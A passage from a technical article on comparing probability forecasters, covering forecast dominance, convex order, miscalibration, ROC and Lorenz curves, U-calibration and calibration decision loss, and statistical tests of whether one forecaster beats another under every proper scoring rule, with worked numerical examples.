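The most familiar source of dominance is the one in Patton's conditions, where one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If both also report the correct probability given what they know, the better-informed one dominates. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) credits this general result to Holzmann and Eulert (2014). At any threshold, someone who acts on the better-informed forecast makes the best decisions that the larger body of information allows. Acting on the other forecast instead is one of the options this information allows, so it can't work out better on average.

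The argument does not require the less-informed forecaster to be correct. Ehm and colleagues cite Tsyplakov (2014) for the stronger result that a forecaster who uses a body of information perfectly dominates anyone who uses the same information or less, however they use it. So only the dominant forecaster has to meet Patton's requirement that models be correct and free of estimation error.

One forecast often draws on all the information behind another because it was made later. A forecaster who makes perfect use of the news will dominate their own earlier forecasts of the same events, since they still know what they knew then. Real forecasters use information imperfectly, but their later forecasts still tend to score better. In 61 quarters that Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed, the average recession forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 one quarter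 ahead, 0.144 two quarters ahead and 0.177 four quarters ahead. The four-quarter score is no better than that of always forecasting the overall recession rate.

### Calibrated forecasters and convex order

Two people rarely have information that fits neatly inside one another's. If both are calibrated, though, we can compare them without asking what they know. Suppose that some event happens on half of all occasions, and that three calibrated forecasters handle it differently:

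- D says 20% half the time and 80% half the time.
- E says 40% half the time and 60% half the time.
- F says 50% on eight occasions in ten, 0% on one and 100% on one.

Any proper score is φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) for some bowl-shaped function φ. When a calibrated forecaster says x, y averages to x, so the last term averages to zero. The expected score is then the average of φ(y) minus the average of φ(x). The average of φ(y) is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, so D beats E under every proper rule exactly when the average of φ over D's forecasts is at least as large as over E's, for every bowl-shaped φ. Mathematicians then say that D's forecasts are greater in *convex order*. Krüger and Ziegel prove that this condition is equivalent to dominance for calibrated forecasters.

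With φ(t) = t², the averages are 0.34 for D, 0.26 for E and 0.30 for F. Subtracting each from 0.5, the average of y², gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20. The log scores, in the same order, are 0.500, 0.673 and 0.555. We can check all the bowl-shaped functions at once by going back to the elementary scores.

| Threshold θ | Expected loss, D | Expected loss, E | Expected loss, F |
|---|---|---|---|
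| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

D and F both dominate E. D scores better than F on Brier and log but doesn't dominate it, because F is better for users with thresholds below 25% or above 75%. Convex order therefore requires more than a larger variance. D's forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and F's only 0.05, but F sometimes forecasts 0% or 100%, and D never does.

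A more intuitive test is whether one set of forecasts can be produced by splitting each forecast in the other set into parts that average to it. E's 40% is the average of two parts 20% and one part 80%, and E's 60% is the average of one part 20% and two parts 80%. Splitting both gives exactly D's forecasts, so D's are greater in convex order. F's forecasts can't be split into D's, because F's 0% can only be split into forecasts of 0%.

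Someone with D's forecasts and a die could also reverse the splitting and imitate E. Whenever D says 20%, they roll the die and report 40% on a one to four and 60% on a five or six. Whenever D says 80%, they report 60% on a one to four and 40% on a five or six. The events they put at 60% then happen 60% of the time (two thirds of 80% plus one third of 20%), just as E's do. Adding random noise can't make a forecast more useful, so D must be at least as useful as E for any decision.

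DeGroot and Fienberg compared calibrated forecasters in this way in 1983. Krüger and Ziegel note that their own theorem coincides with DeGroot and Fienberg's when the event is yes/no and the forecasters use finitely many probabilities. The idea goes back to David Blackwell, who showed in the early 1950s that one statistical experiment is at least as valuable as another to every decision maker exactly when adding noise to the first experiment's results can reproduce the second's.

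D and F are a yes/no version of Patton's example of a modest signal and a rare warning, and neither dominates the other. But one forecaster can dominate another even when they have no information in common. In an example from Krüger and Ziegel, the outcome is a sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution and mean zero. One forecaster sees two of the quantities, and the other sees only one of the remaining two. The forecaster who sees two dominates because their forecasts are more spread out in convex order.

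In a similar example with real data, they compared two forecasts of the volatility of the Dow Jones index over 3,580 trading days. One used the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, and the other used past returns. Both looked calibrated, and the VIX forecasts were more spread out. A test rejected the claim that the forecast from past returns dominates, but not the claim that the VIX forecast does.

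### How miscalibration breaks the guarantee

Without calibration, more spread can mean more overconfidence rather than more information. Suppose D has the same information but says 1% instead of 20%, and 99% instead of 80%. D still knows more than E in Blackwell's sense, because anyone who knew how D exaggerates could convert the forecasts back to 20% and 80%. But a user who takes D's forecasts at face value has an expected loss of 0.10 at every threshold from 1% to 99%, while a user of E's forecasts has a lower expected loss at thresholds below 20% or above 80%. D's Brier score is 0.196, still better than E's 0.240, but D's log score is 0.929, worse than E's 0.673.

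B and A are another example. B discriminated perfectly in the ten-question sample, so no forecaster could be more informative in Blackwell's sense, but A beats B on the Brier score and C dominates B. Blackwell's ordering, unlike a proper score, assumes that users know how to reinterpret the forecasts.

Recalibration corrects this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event when that forecast is given. In expectation, the corrected forecasts score at least as well as the originals under every proper rule, a result that Dimitriadis and colleagues trace to Schervish and to Holzmann and Eulert. It follows from the argument about information, because the corrected forecast makes perfect use of the information in the original. In practice, people have to estimate the correction from past questions, and the result is not guaranteed to hold if the estimate is poor.

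One forecaster can also dominate another when both are miscalibrated. Krüger and Ziegel consider forecasters who share the same information and report the correct probability plus an error. Errors of any given size are equally likely to be upward or downward, and they are independent of the outcome given the shared information. If one forecaster's errors are less likely than the other's to exceed any given size, that forecaster dominates.

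This is because a user makes the wrong choice only if the error carries the forecast past their threshold. When errors are symmetric, the chance of this is half the chance that the error is larger than the distance to the threshold. That chance is lower at every distance for the forecaster with smaller errors. If the true probability is 20%, someone who says 10% or 30% at random dominates someone who says 5% or 35% at random, because both make errors on both sides of 20% and the first forecaster's are smaller. But someone who always says 10% doesn't dominate someone who always says 35%, because their errors mislead users whose thresholds are on opposite sides of 20%.

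### ROC and Lorenz curves

Many fields compare forecasters with a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. To draw one, an analyst chooses a cutoff and flags every question with a forecast above it. The *hit rate* is the share of events flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of non-events flagged. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff falls from 100% to 0%, and a higher curve is better.

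The ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it ignores calibration. On the ten questions, B and C both discriminated perfectly, so they have the same curve, with an area of 1 under it, compared with 0.75 for A. The curve doesn't show that C dominates B, and it ranks B above A, which the Brier score doesn't.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasters cross exactly as often as their Murphy curves, so one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere exactly when its forecaster dominates. They assume that both outcomes are possible and, roughly, that the two distributions of forecasts switch order only a finite number of times. The second assumption always holds if one of the forecasters uses only finitely many probabilities.

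Each point on a ROC curve is a policy about which questions to act on. The best point depends on how much a user minds false alarms. Users who take a calibrated forecast literally choose the point that is best for them, so between two calibrated forecasts, every such user does better with the one whose curve is higher everywhere. An overconfident version of a calibrated forecast has the same curve, but some users who take it literally choose the wrong point.

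D's ROC curve passes through a false alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 80%. F's starts at a hit rate of 20% with no false alarms, then rises in a straight line to a hit rate of 100% with 80% false alarms. The two curves cross twice, as do the Murphy curves. The areas under the ROC curves, 0.80 for D and 0.68 for F, don't show these crossings, and neither does a single proper score. As Hand argued in 2009, using the area also amounts to weighting the thresholds differently for each forecaster, so comparing two areas means comparing scores from two different rules.

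Economists use *Lorenz curves* to show how unequal incomes are. A forecaster's Lorenz curve plots the share of the total probability in the lowest 10% of their forecasts, then the lowest 20%, and so on. A lower curve means more unequal forecasts, which is good if they are calibrated.

| Lowest share of forecasts | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 80% |

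D's curve is below E's throughout and crosses F's twice. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, show that the Lorenz and Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters always cross equally often. This extends the ROC curve result from yes/no events to forecasts of a quantity's average, such as the average cost of an insurance claim. In their general set-up, they assume that the quantity is never negative, that forecasts match it on average, and that forecasts vary continuously, so no single value keeps recurring.

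People who forecast in round numbers violate the last of these assumptions. For yes/no events that doesn't matter, because the result also follows from the proof by Dimitriadis and colleagues. If you flag the top half of a calibrated forecaster's forecasts, the hit rate is 1 minus the height of the Lorenz curve at 50%. For example, D has a hit rate of 80% and a Lorenz height of 20%. The same relationship holds for any other share. The ROC and Lorenz curves therefore contain the same information, and two forecasters' ROC curves cross as often as their Lorenz curves do, whether or not forecasts repeat.

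According to Delong and Wüthrich, Lorenz curves that don't cross are very rare in practice. For curves that cross exactly once, they give conditions where one forecaster is still better under a narrower set of rules.

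## Measuring the worst case across rules

When two Murphy curves cross, neither forecaster dominates, but the crossing could matter a lot or hardly at all. One way to tell is to find the proper rule under which a forecaster does worst relative to a comparison forecast, and report how badly they do under that rule. Comparing a forecaster with a constant forecast shows whether users with unknown thresholds can safely rely on them, while comparing two forecasters shows how much a user could lose by choosing the wrong one.

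### Regret against the base rate

Kleinberg and colleagues first compare a forecaster with a constant forecast, which gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened (the base rate). Nobody knows that share in advance, but in hindsight no other constant forecast beats it under any proper rule. The forecaster's *regret* under a rule is their average penalty minus the constant forecast's. If regret is positive, users with that rule would have done better to ignore the forecaster.

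A good Brier score doesn't prevent this. In their example, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the Brier regret is −0.05. Suppose a user must bet on every question at nine-to-one odds. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet against it loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. Betting on the event is better whenever its probability is above 10%.

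Someone who relies on the 50% forecast always bets on the event and wins 0.4 per question on average. Someone who follows the forecaster bets against every event forecast at 0% and wins only 0.3. Betting against these events saves a little on the 40% of questions where the 0% forecast is right, but loses more on the 10% where the event happens anyway.

If the forecaster were right only 75% of the time, their Brier score would tie with the constant forecast's, and the bettor's regret would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that similar examples exist for every bounded proper rule, with a forecaster who has no regret under that rule but substantial regret under another, so replacing the Brier score with another bounded rule wouldn't help.

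They therefore propose taking the maximum. A forecaster's *U-calibration error* is their largest regret under any proper rule whose penalties stay between −1 and 1. Some such limit is necessary, because multiplying a rule by ten also multiplies the regret by ten. (They add up regret over all questions. The figures here are averages per question.)

### V-shaped rules

The decomposition into thresholds lets us find the worst case without trying every bounded rule. For each threshold v, Kleinberg and colleagues define a *V-shaped rule*. The name comes from the graph of the rule's expected penalty for an honest forecast p, −|p − v|, which is an upside-down V. The rule's penalty is twice the elementary score for v, minus an amount that depends only on the outcome. Regret under the rule is therefore twice the gap at v between the forecaster's Murphy curve and the constant forecast's.

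The largest of these regrets is at least half the U-calibration error. This follows from a limit on the total threshold weight w(θ) of any rule with penalties between −1 and 1. If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 100% to 0% raises the penalty by the integral of (1 − θ)w(θ). If it doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 0% to 100% raises the penalty by the integral of θw(θ). Neither increase can be more than 2, so the total weight, which is the sum of the two integrals, is at most 4. A V-shaped rule has a weight of 2, all on one threshold, so the regret under any such rule is a sum of V-shaped regrets with multipliers that add up to at most 2.

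The nine-to-one example reaches this limit. The forecaster who is right 80% of the time has a V-shaped regret of 0.2 − v for thresholds v up to 50% and the mirror image above 50%, so the regret approaches 0.2 at both ends. The sum of a V-shaped rule with a threshold near 0% and one with a threshold near 100% still has penalties between −1 and 1, and the forecaster's regret under it approaches 0.4.

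Calculating V-shaped regret takes only counting. If a user's threshold is below the base rate, the constant forecast tells them to act every time, while the forecaster sometimes tells them to hold back. Holding back loses 1 − v if the event happens and saves v if it doesn't. For forecaster A and a threshold of 1%, one question in ten is an event that A's followers miss, and eight are needless actions that they avoid:

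0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.091.

Doubling this gives a V-shaped regret of 0.182. At thresholds above the base rate, users of the constant forecast never act, so the regret is what B's followers lose by acting. With a threshold just below 30%, they act on all ten questions and lose 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 0.20 after doubling. As with dominance, we only need to check thresholds at and just below the stated probabilities.

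### A guarantee without any knowledge

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can achieve low regret under every bounded rule at once over a long series of yes/no questions. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the questions, and the result holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method picks the outcomes.

The obvious method, forecasting the share of past events that happened, can do worse than a constant forecast. Suppose the events alternate, starting with one that happens, and the first forecast is 50%. The forecast is then exactly 50% before every event that happens and above 50% before every event that doesn't. A user who acts only when the forecast is above 50% is therefore wrong every time, whereas the same user would be wrong only half the time with a constant forecast of 50%.

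The solution is to add randomness to the running share. Kleinberg and colleagues choose the noise so that, whatever a user's threshold, the user's chance of acting depends smoothly on how far the running share is from that threshold. This chance is the same as if the user had ignored the forecasts and run Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gradually favours whichever option has done better so far. The noise shrinks over time. Halfway through a series of 10,000 questions, about three quarters of the forecasts are within two percentage points of the running share.

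Over T questions, the expected total U-calibration error of this method grows no faster than a multiple of √T, so the average error per question shrinks like 1/√T. No method can improve on that rate. Ignoring constants, the average error is 0.01 after 10,000 questions.

Calibration also protects every user, but takes longer to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a forecaster's regret under any rule with penalties between −1 and 1 is at most four times their *calibration error*, the average gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability occur. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 how to make this error shrink like T^(−1/3) over T questions against any adversary, and Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can do better than T^(−0.472). Again ignoring constants, these rates give 0.046 and 0.013 after 10,000 questions. Hu and Wu report in *Calibration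 Error for Decision Making* (2024) that Dagan and colleagues later improved both bounds.

Calibration error can also be large when no user is at risk. Suppose that half of all events happen, and a forecaster gives a probability slightly above 50% for each event that happens and slightly below 50% for each one that doesn't, never using the same probability twice. Because each probability occurs only once, the observed frequency at that probability is either 0% or 100%, and the calibration error is almost 0.5. But every forecast is slightly closer to the outcome than 50% is, so no user does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%.

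### Calibration error for decisions

U-calibration tests whether a user would have gained by replacing all the forecasts with one number. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Decision Loss* uses a finer correction, recalibration, and is the largest average gain from it in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is zero only for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. U-calibration error can also be zero for a badly calibrated one, such as Hu and Wu's example of someone who says 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. These forecasts are at least as useful to every user as a constant 50%, so their U-calibration error is zero. Their Calibration Decision Loss is 0.25, because users with thresholds just below 25% act needlessly and those with thresholds of 75% or slightly more fail to act.

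Ordinary calibration error often overstates such losses, because an error hurts a user only if it moves the forecast across their decision threshold. Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 questions using 100 evenly spaced probabilities equally often, and each probability is 10 percentage points away from the true frequency, so the calibration error is 0.10. For someone who earns 1 for correctly guessing whether an event will happen and 0 for guessing wrong, these errors can change the guess only when the forecast is within 10 points of 50%. That is about a fifth of the questions. Correcting the forecasts would raise that person's expected earnings by at most 0.2 on each of these, or about 0.04 averaged over all questions.

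Using this observation, Hu and Wu designed a method whose expected Calibration Decision Loss shrinks like (log T)/√T, close to the best possible rate of 1/√T and faster than any method can reduce ordinary calibration error. Their guarantee holds for any number of options in the decision, whereas a similar one in Roth and Shi's *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) weakens as the number of options grows. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls Hu and Wu's measure "actionable" because a low value limits the loss in every bounded decision.

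Whether users need this stronger protection depends on what they are forecasting. Kleinberg and colleagues think it may be worth insisting on calibration if someone with a stake in the user's decision controls the event. An opponent in a game, for example, could exploit predictable errors. The researchers see no obvious benefit over U-calibration in forecasting the weather, which no such person controls.

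### Rates for more outcomes and smoother rules

For questions with K possible answers, the original method of Kleinberg and colleagues had total regret of at most a multiple of K√T. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2024) reduced this bound to a multiple of √(KT) by using random noise that is usually small instead of noise spread evenly over a range. With 100 possible answers, this is a tenfold improvement. The paper also proved that no method can do better.

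Both results limit the expected regret under any one rule fixed in advance. Strictly, U-calibration uses the worst rule, chosen after the forecasts are made, and the best possible rate for this stricter measure is still unknown when there are more than two outcomes. Full calibration is much harder to achieve. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that the number of questions needed for a small calibration error grows exponentially in a power of the smaller of two quantities, the number of possible outcomes and the inverse of the error.

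Luo and his co-authors also found that much of the difficulty comes from rules with sudden jumps. If the penalty changes gradually with the forecast, as in the Brier and spherical scores, total regret grows only like log T when the forecaster reports the running share without noise. After 10,000 questions, log T is about 9 and √T is 100. The alternating example shows why the same method fails for a user with a sharp threshold.

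Foster and Hart found a similar difference for calibration. The calibration part of a forecaster's Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Under any bounded proper rule, the calibration part of the score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration score. If the rule also changes gradually, it is at most a constant times the Brier calibration score itself. With both constants equal to 1, a Brier calibration score of 0.0001 guarantees a calibration score of at most 0.01 under every bounded proper rule, and at most 0.0001 under those that change gradually. A method that achieves calibration in the Brier sense therefore achieves it under all bounded proper rules.

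### Why these measures don't rank forecasters

The next table applies both measures to the ten questions and adds two forecasters for comparison. To put the measures on the same scale, the table uses Hu and Wu's limit, under which the penalties for a given outcome may differ by at most 1. Kleinberg and colleagues allow a difference of 2, so their U-calibration figures would be twice as large.

| Forecaster | U-calibration error | Calibration Decision Loss |
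|---|---|---|
| A | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| B | 0.143 | 0.343 |
| C | 0 | 0.200 |
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Always right, with 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

U-calibration error is positive for A and B, each of whom would have left some users worse off than the constant forecast. But it is zero for C, for someone who always says 20%, and for someone who foresees everything. Hu and Wu point out that the measure can't go below zero, because the maximum includes a trivial decision in which the user's choice makes no difference. A forecaster who is far more useful than the base rate therefore scores no better than the base rate itself. The calibrated forecasters D, E and F also all get zero in expectation, although D and F both dominate E.

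Calibration Decision Loss is even less suitable for ranking because it puts the constant forecast ahead of C, although C dominates the constant forecast in the sample. Both measures capture how much users could lose by taking a forecaster at face value. A forecaster with no information can therefore do well on them if its forecasts reflect that lack of information, as the noisy running share does.

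Neither measure covers the log score, because its penalties have no upper limit. A forecaster can therefore ignore a rare risk completely and still have a low U-calibration error. Suppose an event happens once in a thousand cases and a forecaster always says 0%. Their log score is infinite, but their U-calibration error is only 0.001 on the table's scale. Users with thresholds near zero lose the most compared with following the base rate, but their loss is only one missed event per thousand questions, with a penalty of about 1.

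### One forecaster against another

Foster and Hart's results show why a guarantee against a constant forecast doesn't determine how a forecaster compares with a rival. Foster and Hart say that one forecaster *calibeats* another if the first's score is at least as good as the second's would be after perfect recalibration. Unlike calibration, calibeating doesn't carry over from the Brier score to other bounded rules. In their counterexample, the reference forecaster says 20% and 80% equally often, as D does, and a second forecaster calibeats the reference under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the two rules differ only in which one they rate as better at separating events.

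They also give a remedy for a second forecaster who sees the rival's forecasts first, which is to aim for calibration within every combination of the two forecasts. On the questions where the rival says 20% and the second forecaster says 40%, for example, the event should happen 40% of the time. A user who already has the second forecast then gains nothing from the rival's, and in the long run the second forecaster does at least as well under every bounded proper rule.

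Most forecasters don't work this way, so we have to measure how far each can fall behind the other. For C and A, we can read this from the gaps between their Murphy curves. C falls furthest behind A just below a threshold of 20%, where C's loss is 0.160 and A's is 0.080, a shortfall of 0.080. A falls furthest behind C at a threshold of 1%, where A's loss is 0.099 and C's is 0.008, a shortfall of 0.091. C is therefore the slightly safer choice by this measure.

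This small lead depends on how the scores are scaled. The elementary score has a maximum penalty of 0.8 for a 20% threshold and 0.99 for a 1% threshold. Hu and Wu divide each V-shaped rule by the larger of its threshold and one minus its threshold, so that the maximum penalty is always 1. On that scale, C's largest shortfall becomes 0.080/0.8 = 0.10. A's shortfall becomes 0.092 at 1%, but between 20% and 50% it is 0.1(1 − θ)/(1 − θ) = 0.10, so the two forecasters are tied.

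A and C remain tied on worst-case shortfall when thresholds are combined. At each threshold θ, neither forecaster trails the other by more than 0.1(1 − θ) in elementary score. Under any proper rule, the total shortfall is therefore at most 0.1 times the integral of (1 − θ)w(θ). That integral is the difference between the penalties for saying 0% and 100% when the event happens, which is at most 1 on this scale, so neither forecaster can trail the other by more than 0.10.

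Each scale corresponds to a different assumption about what users have at stake. Without rescaling, the elementary scores treat the preventable loss as the same for every user. Dividing them by θ treats the cost of the precaution as the same instead. Hu and Wu's scale makes the worse of the two mistakes equally bad for every user. The table shows the largest shortfall under each assumption, including for the comparison between C and B.

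| What is equal for all users | C behind A | A behind C | C behind B | B behind C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss that acting prevents | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.240 |
| The costlier mistake | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.343 |
| The price of acting | 0.400 | 9.100 | 0 | 0.800 |

If acting costs every user the same amount, A looks very bad, because a user with a 1% threshold is protecting something worth 100 times the cost of the precaution. Other choices of stakes can just as easily make C look worse than A. On the scale in the first row, tripling the stakes of every user with a threshold of 60% or more raises C's largest shortfall to 0.120 but leaves A's at 0.091, because A never does worse than C at those thresholds.

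Kleinberg and colleagues mention that the factor of two disappears if they limit how steeply a rule's expected penalty can change with the probability, instead of limiting the penalties themselves. The worst V-shaped rule then gives the U-calibration error exactly. For yes/no events, limiting the steepness amounts to limiting the total threshold weight, as in the first row of the table.

Whenever two curves cross, either forecaster can have the larger worst shortfall, depending on the scale. Anyone who reports a worst shortfall should therefore state the scale and explain why it suits the people who will use the forecasts. Dominance needs no such explanation because it holds on every scale. B's shortfall against C changes from row to row, but C's shortfall against B is zero in every row, since zero multiplied by any positive number is still zero.

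## Testing and reporting a result that holds under every rule

C beats B under every proper rule and on every scale on the ten questions they answered, but such a result can be luck. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, one forecaster always says 40%, and another always says 60%. Neither dominates in expectation, because they err on opposite sides of the truth. But in a sample, the 60% forecaster dominates if at least 60% of the events happen, and the 40% forecaster dominates if at most 40% do. One of them dominates 75% of the time with ten questions, but only 6% of the time with 100.

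Murphy curves can also cross by chance. Ehm and colleagues compared inflation forecasts from two surveys over 129 quarters. The curves crossed prominently, but the 95% bands around their difference included zero everywhere.

### From one threshold to the whole curve

The usual test for a single rule comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). An analyst takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average. If the ratio is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96, the analyst rejects equal expected scores at the 5% level. Pairing the scores by question reduces noise because a hard question usually raises both forecasters' penalties, and much of that increase cancels in the difference.

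On the ten questions, A's Brier score is 0.035 worse than C's, with a standard error of 0.088. On the log score, the gap is 0.198 and the standard error 0.433. Both gaps are less than half a standard error, because one question accounts for most of the variation. Ten questions are also too few for this test, which relies on a large-sample approximation.

The elementary score is a proper rule, so the same test works at any single threshold. Repeating the test at every threshold gives the kind of confidence band that Ehm and colleagues draw. But the band's 95% confidence applies only to one threshold chosen in advance, and anyone who scans the diagram for places where the band excludes zero is running many tests.

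Suppose two forecasters are equally good at every threshold, and their questions fall into ten unrelated groups. In the first group they disagree only at thresholds below 10%, in the second only between 10% and 20%, and so on. If the analyst checks one threshold in each range, the chance that the 95% band excludes zero at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In real data, neighbouring thresholds share many questions, so the problem is usually smaller, but it remains.

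A *simultaneous* band contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. In the example with ten groups, it extends 2.80 standard errors on either side of the estimates instead of 1.96. For real data, analysts can find the width by bootstrapping. They draw questions at random with replacement, recompute the curve of differences, and record the new curve's largest distance from the original at any threshold. They repeat this thousands of times and set the band's half-width to the distance that 95% of the new curves stay within.

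This band also covers rules chosen later, because the score difference under any rule is a weighted sum of the differences along the curve. If the band's half-width is h, the true Brier difference is within 2h of the sample value, since the Brier weights total 2. The same band gives limits for every other rule with a finite total weight. The log score's total weight is infinite, so it needs a band that narrows towards 0 and 100%.

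### Tests of dominance

*Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (Ehm and Krüger, 2017) tests the null hypothesis that forecaster 1 dominates forecaster 2, meaning that forecaster 1's expected loss, averaged over the questions, is no higher than forecaster 2's at any threshold. The expected loss on each question is conditional on everything that happened before it.

In their test, the analyst tosses a coin for each question and swaps the two forecasters' labels if it lands heads. A swap flips the sign of that question's score difference at every threshold. After each round of tosses, the analyst recomputes the curve of differences. The analyst then counts how often the recomputed curve is at least as unfavorable to forecaster 1 as the real one.

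The test statistic for the null hypothesis that B dominates C is the maximum, across thresholds, of B's loss minus C's. This maximum occurs just below a threshold of 30%, where the entire difference comes from the eight "no" questions. A shuffled curve reaches the same height only if shuffling leaves the B and C labels unchanged on all eight questions, so the p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004.

Ehm and Krüger show that the test has the right error rate in large samples if the two forecasters are equally good on every question. In other cases where the null holds, the guarantee depends on an inequality that they conjecture but don't prove. They searched numerically for a counterexample and found none. In simulations with 200 observations, the test rejected the null about 5% of the time when the forecasters were equally good, and less often when forecaster 1 was better.

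Yen and Yen (2017), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions*, test the similar null hypothesis that a benchmark's expected loss is no higher than a competitor's at any threshold. Their expectations don't condition on the past, and they assume that forecasts and outcomes are statistically stable over time. They also use the highest point of the curve, but get the critical value from a bootstrap that resamples runs of consecutive periods to preserve the dependence between neighbouring periods.

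In one simulation, two forecasts had the same expected squared error but differed under another loss function suitable for forecasts of an average. A Diebold–Mariano test using squared error rarely found a difference, while Yen and Yen's test usually did. In large samples, the false-positive rate of Yen and Yen's test is exact if the forecasters are equally good at every threshold. It is generally not exact in other cases covered by the null hypothesis, which can reduce the test's power. Krüger and Ziegel also list Barendse and Patton (2019) among the methods for checking whether a ranking holds across scoring functions.

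Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2023), in *Robust forecast superiority testing with an application to assessing pools of expert forecasters*, improve on a test they published in 2017. The older test had the correct error rate only in the least favourable case, while the new one controls the error rate across the whole null hypothesis. But the null hypothesis in this line of work is that a benchmark is at least as good as its competitors under every penalty that grows with the forecast error, or under every such penalty that is also convex. For yes/no events, both sets of penalties include improper scoring rules.

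The difference matters for D and E, the calibrated forecasters who say 20% or 80% and 40% or 60%, respectively. One convex penalty is zero for errors of up to 70 percentage points and then rises steadily. Under it, D has an average penalty of 0.02 because D is off by 80 points a fifth of the time, while E has a penalty of zero because E is never off by more than 60 points. With enough data, a test across all convex penalties would therefore reject D's superiority, even though D dominates E under every proper rule.

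### Failing to reject dominance

Yen and Yen write that if their test doesn't reject the null, there is evidence that the benchmark is at least as good under every consistent loss function. This overstates the evidence, because a test on a small sample may fail to reject even a false null. With the highest point as the statistic, sign randomization gives a p-value of 0.50 both for the null that A dominates C and for the null that C dominates A. Neither null is rejected, but both can be true only if A and C are equally good at every threshold.

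A p-value close to 1 doesn't establish dominance either. If a forecaster's curve is never above the rival's in the sample, the data contain no evidence against dominance, so the p-value is close to 1 whether there are ten questions or 10,000.

To show that one forecaster is better throughout a range of thresholds, an analyst has to take as the null hypothesis that the forecaster is no better at one or more thresholds in that range. They fix the range in advance and check whether the pointwise band stays below zero throughout it. Pointwise bands are enough because, if the claim is false, it is false at some particular threshold, and the band could lie below zero there only by missing the true value. If the analyst picks the range after seeing the curve, they need the simultaneous band.

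The range of thresholds can't run from 0 to 100%, because users of the two forecasters make the same choices at very low and very high thresholds, so the difference in score there is zero. A more practical claim is that a forecaster isn't worse by more than some small margin at any threshold. The top edge of the simultaneous band shows how large that margin has to be, and so gives an upper limit on the worst shortfall in elementary score.

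### Recession forecasts

In the recession forecasts that Ehm and colleagues analysed, the professional survey dominated the interest-rate model in a sample of 186 quarters. The pointwise bands excluded zero at low thresholds, so the evidence is clearest for users who would act on a small risk of recession.

Ehm and Krüger tested for dominance in both directions on these data. One test statistic was the area where the curve of differences is inconsistent with the null hypothesis. The other was the same area computed with squared heights, which gives more weight to large differences.

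| Null hypothesis | p-value, area | p-value, squared heights |
|---|---|---|
| The survey dominates the model | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| The model dominates the survey | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The second row indicates that the survey is better for at least some users and that this is unlikely to be due to chance. The first row adds little to what the diagram already shows. We can therefore reject dominance by the model, while dominance by the survey in expectation is plausible but unproven.

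The result also applies only to forecasts for the current quarter. Ehm and colleagues note that the model does relatively better at longer horizons, where the panel's more recent information matters less. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a study of Bank of England forecasts, also found that results varied with the horizon. In the earlier of two periods, an advantage was significant under all loss functions only for the current quarter and eight quarters ahead. In the later period, the test results depended heavily on the loss function.

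### Questions that resolve over time

While a forecasting tournament is under way, people check the leaderboard whenever a question resolves. If they repeat an ordinary test each time and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a winner far too often. Sequential methods account for the repeated checks. Choe and Ramdas, for example, developed confidence intervals for the average score difference that stay valid no matter how often people check them.

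One way to test dominance sequentially is to bet against the null hypothesis that, on each new question, B's expected loss is no higher than C's at any threshold, given the questions already resolved. The stake at each threshold starts at 1 and is multiplied after each question by 1 plus B's loss minus C's at that threshold. Under the null, no stake grows on average, so the average stake across thresholds doesn't either. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this average ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

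After the ten questions, the average stake is only 1.6. If the next twenty questions followed the same pattern, it would reach 26, which is enough to reject the null. The fixed-sample test gave a p-value of 0.004 after ten questions, so a test that lets us look at the results at any time has less power.

Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, use related statistics called e-values to choose between two forecasting methods under a given scoring rule. Their procedure stops when the evidence crosses a preset boundary, which is certain to happen eventually. The procedure's error rates hold in small samples, whereas they point out that the Diebold–Mariano test and its relatives are valid only in large samples.

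### Correlated questions and missing answers

A forecaster who misjudges one election may get twenty questions about it wrong. If 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the average difference is only about as precise as an average over 33 independent questions.

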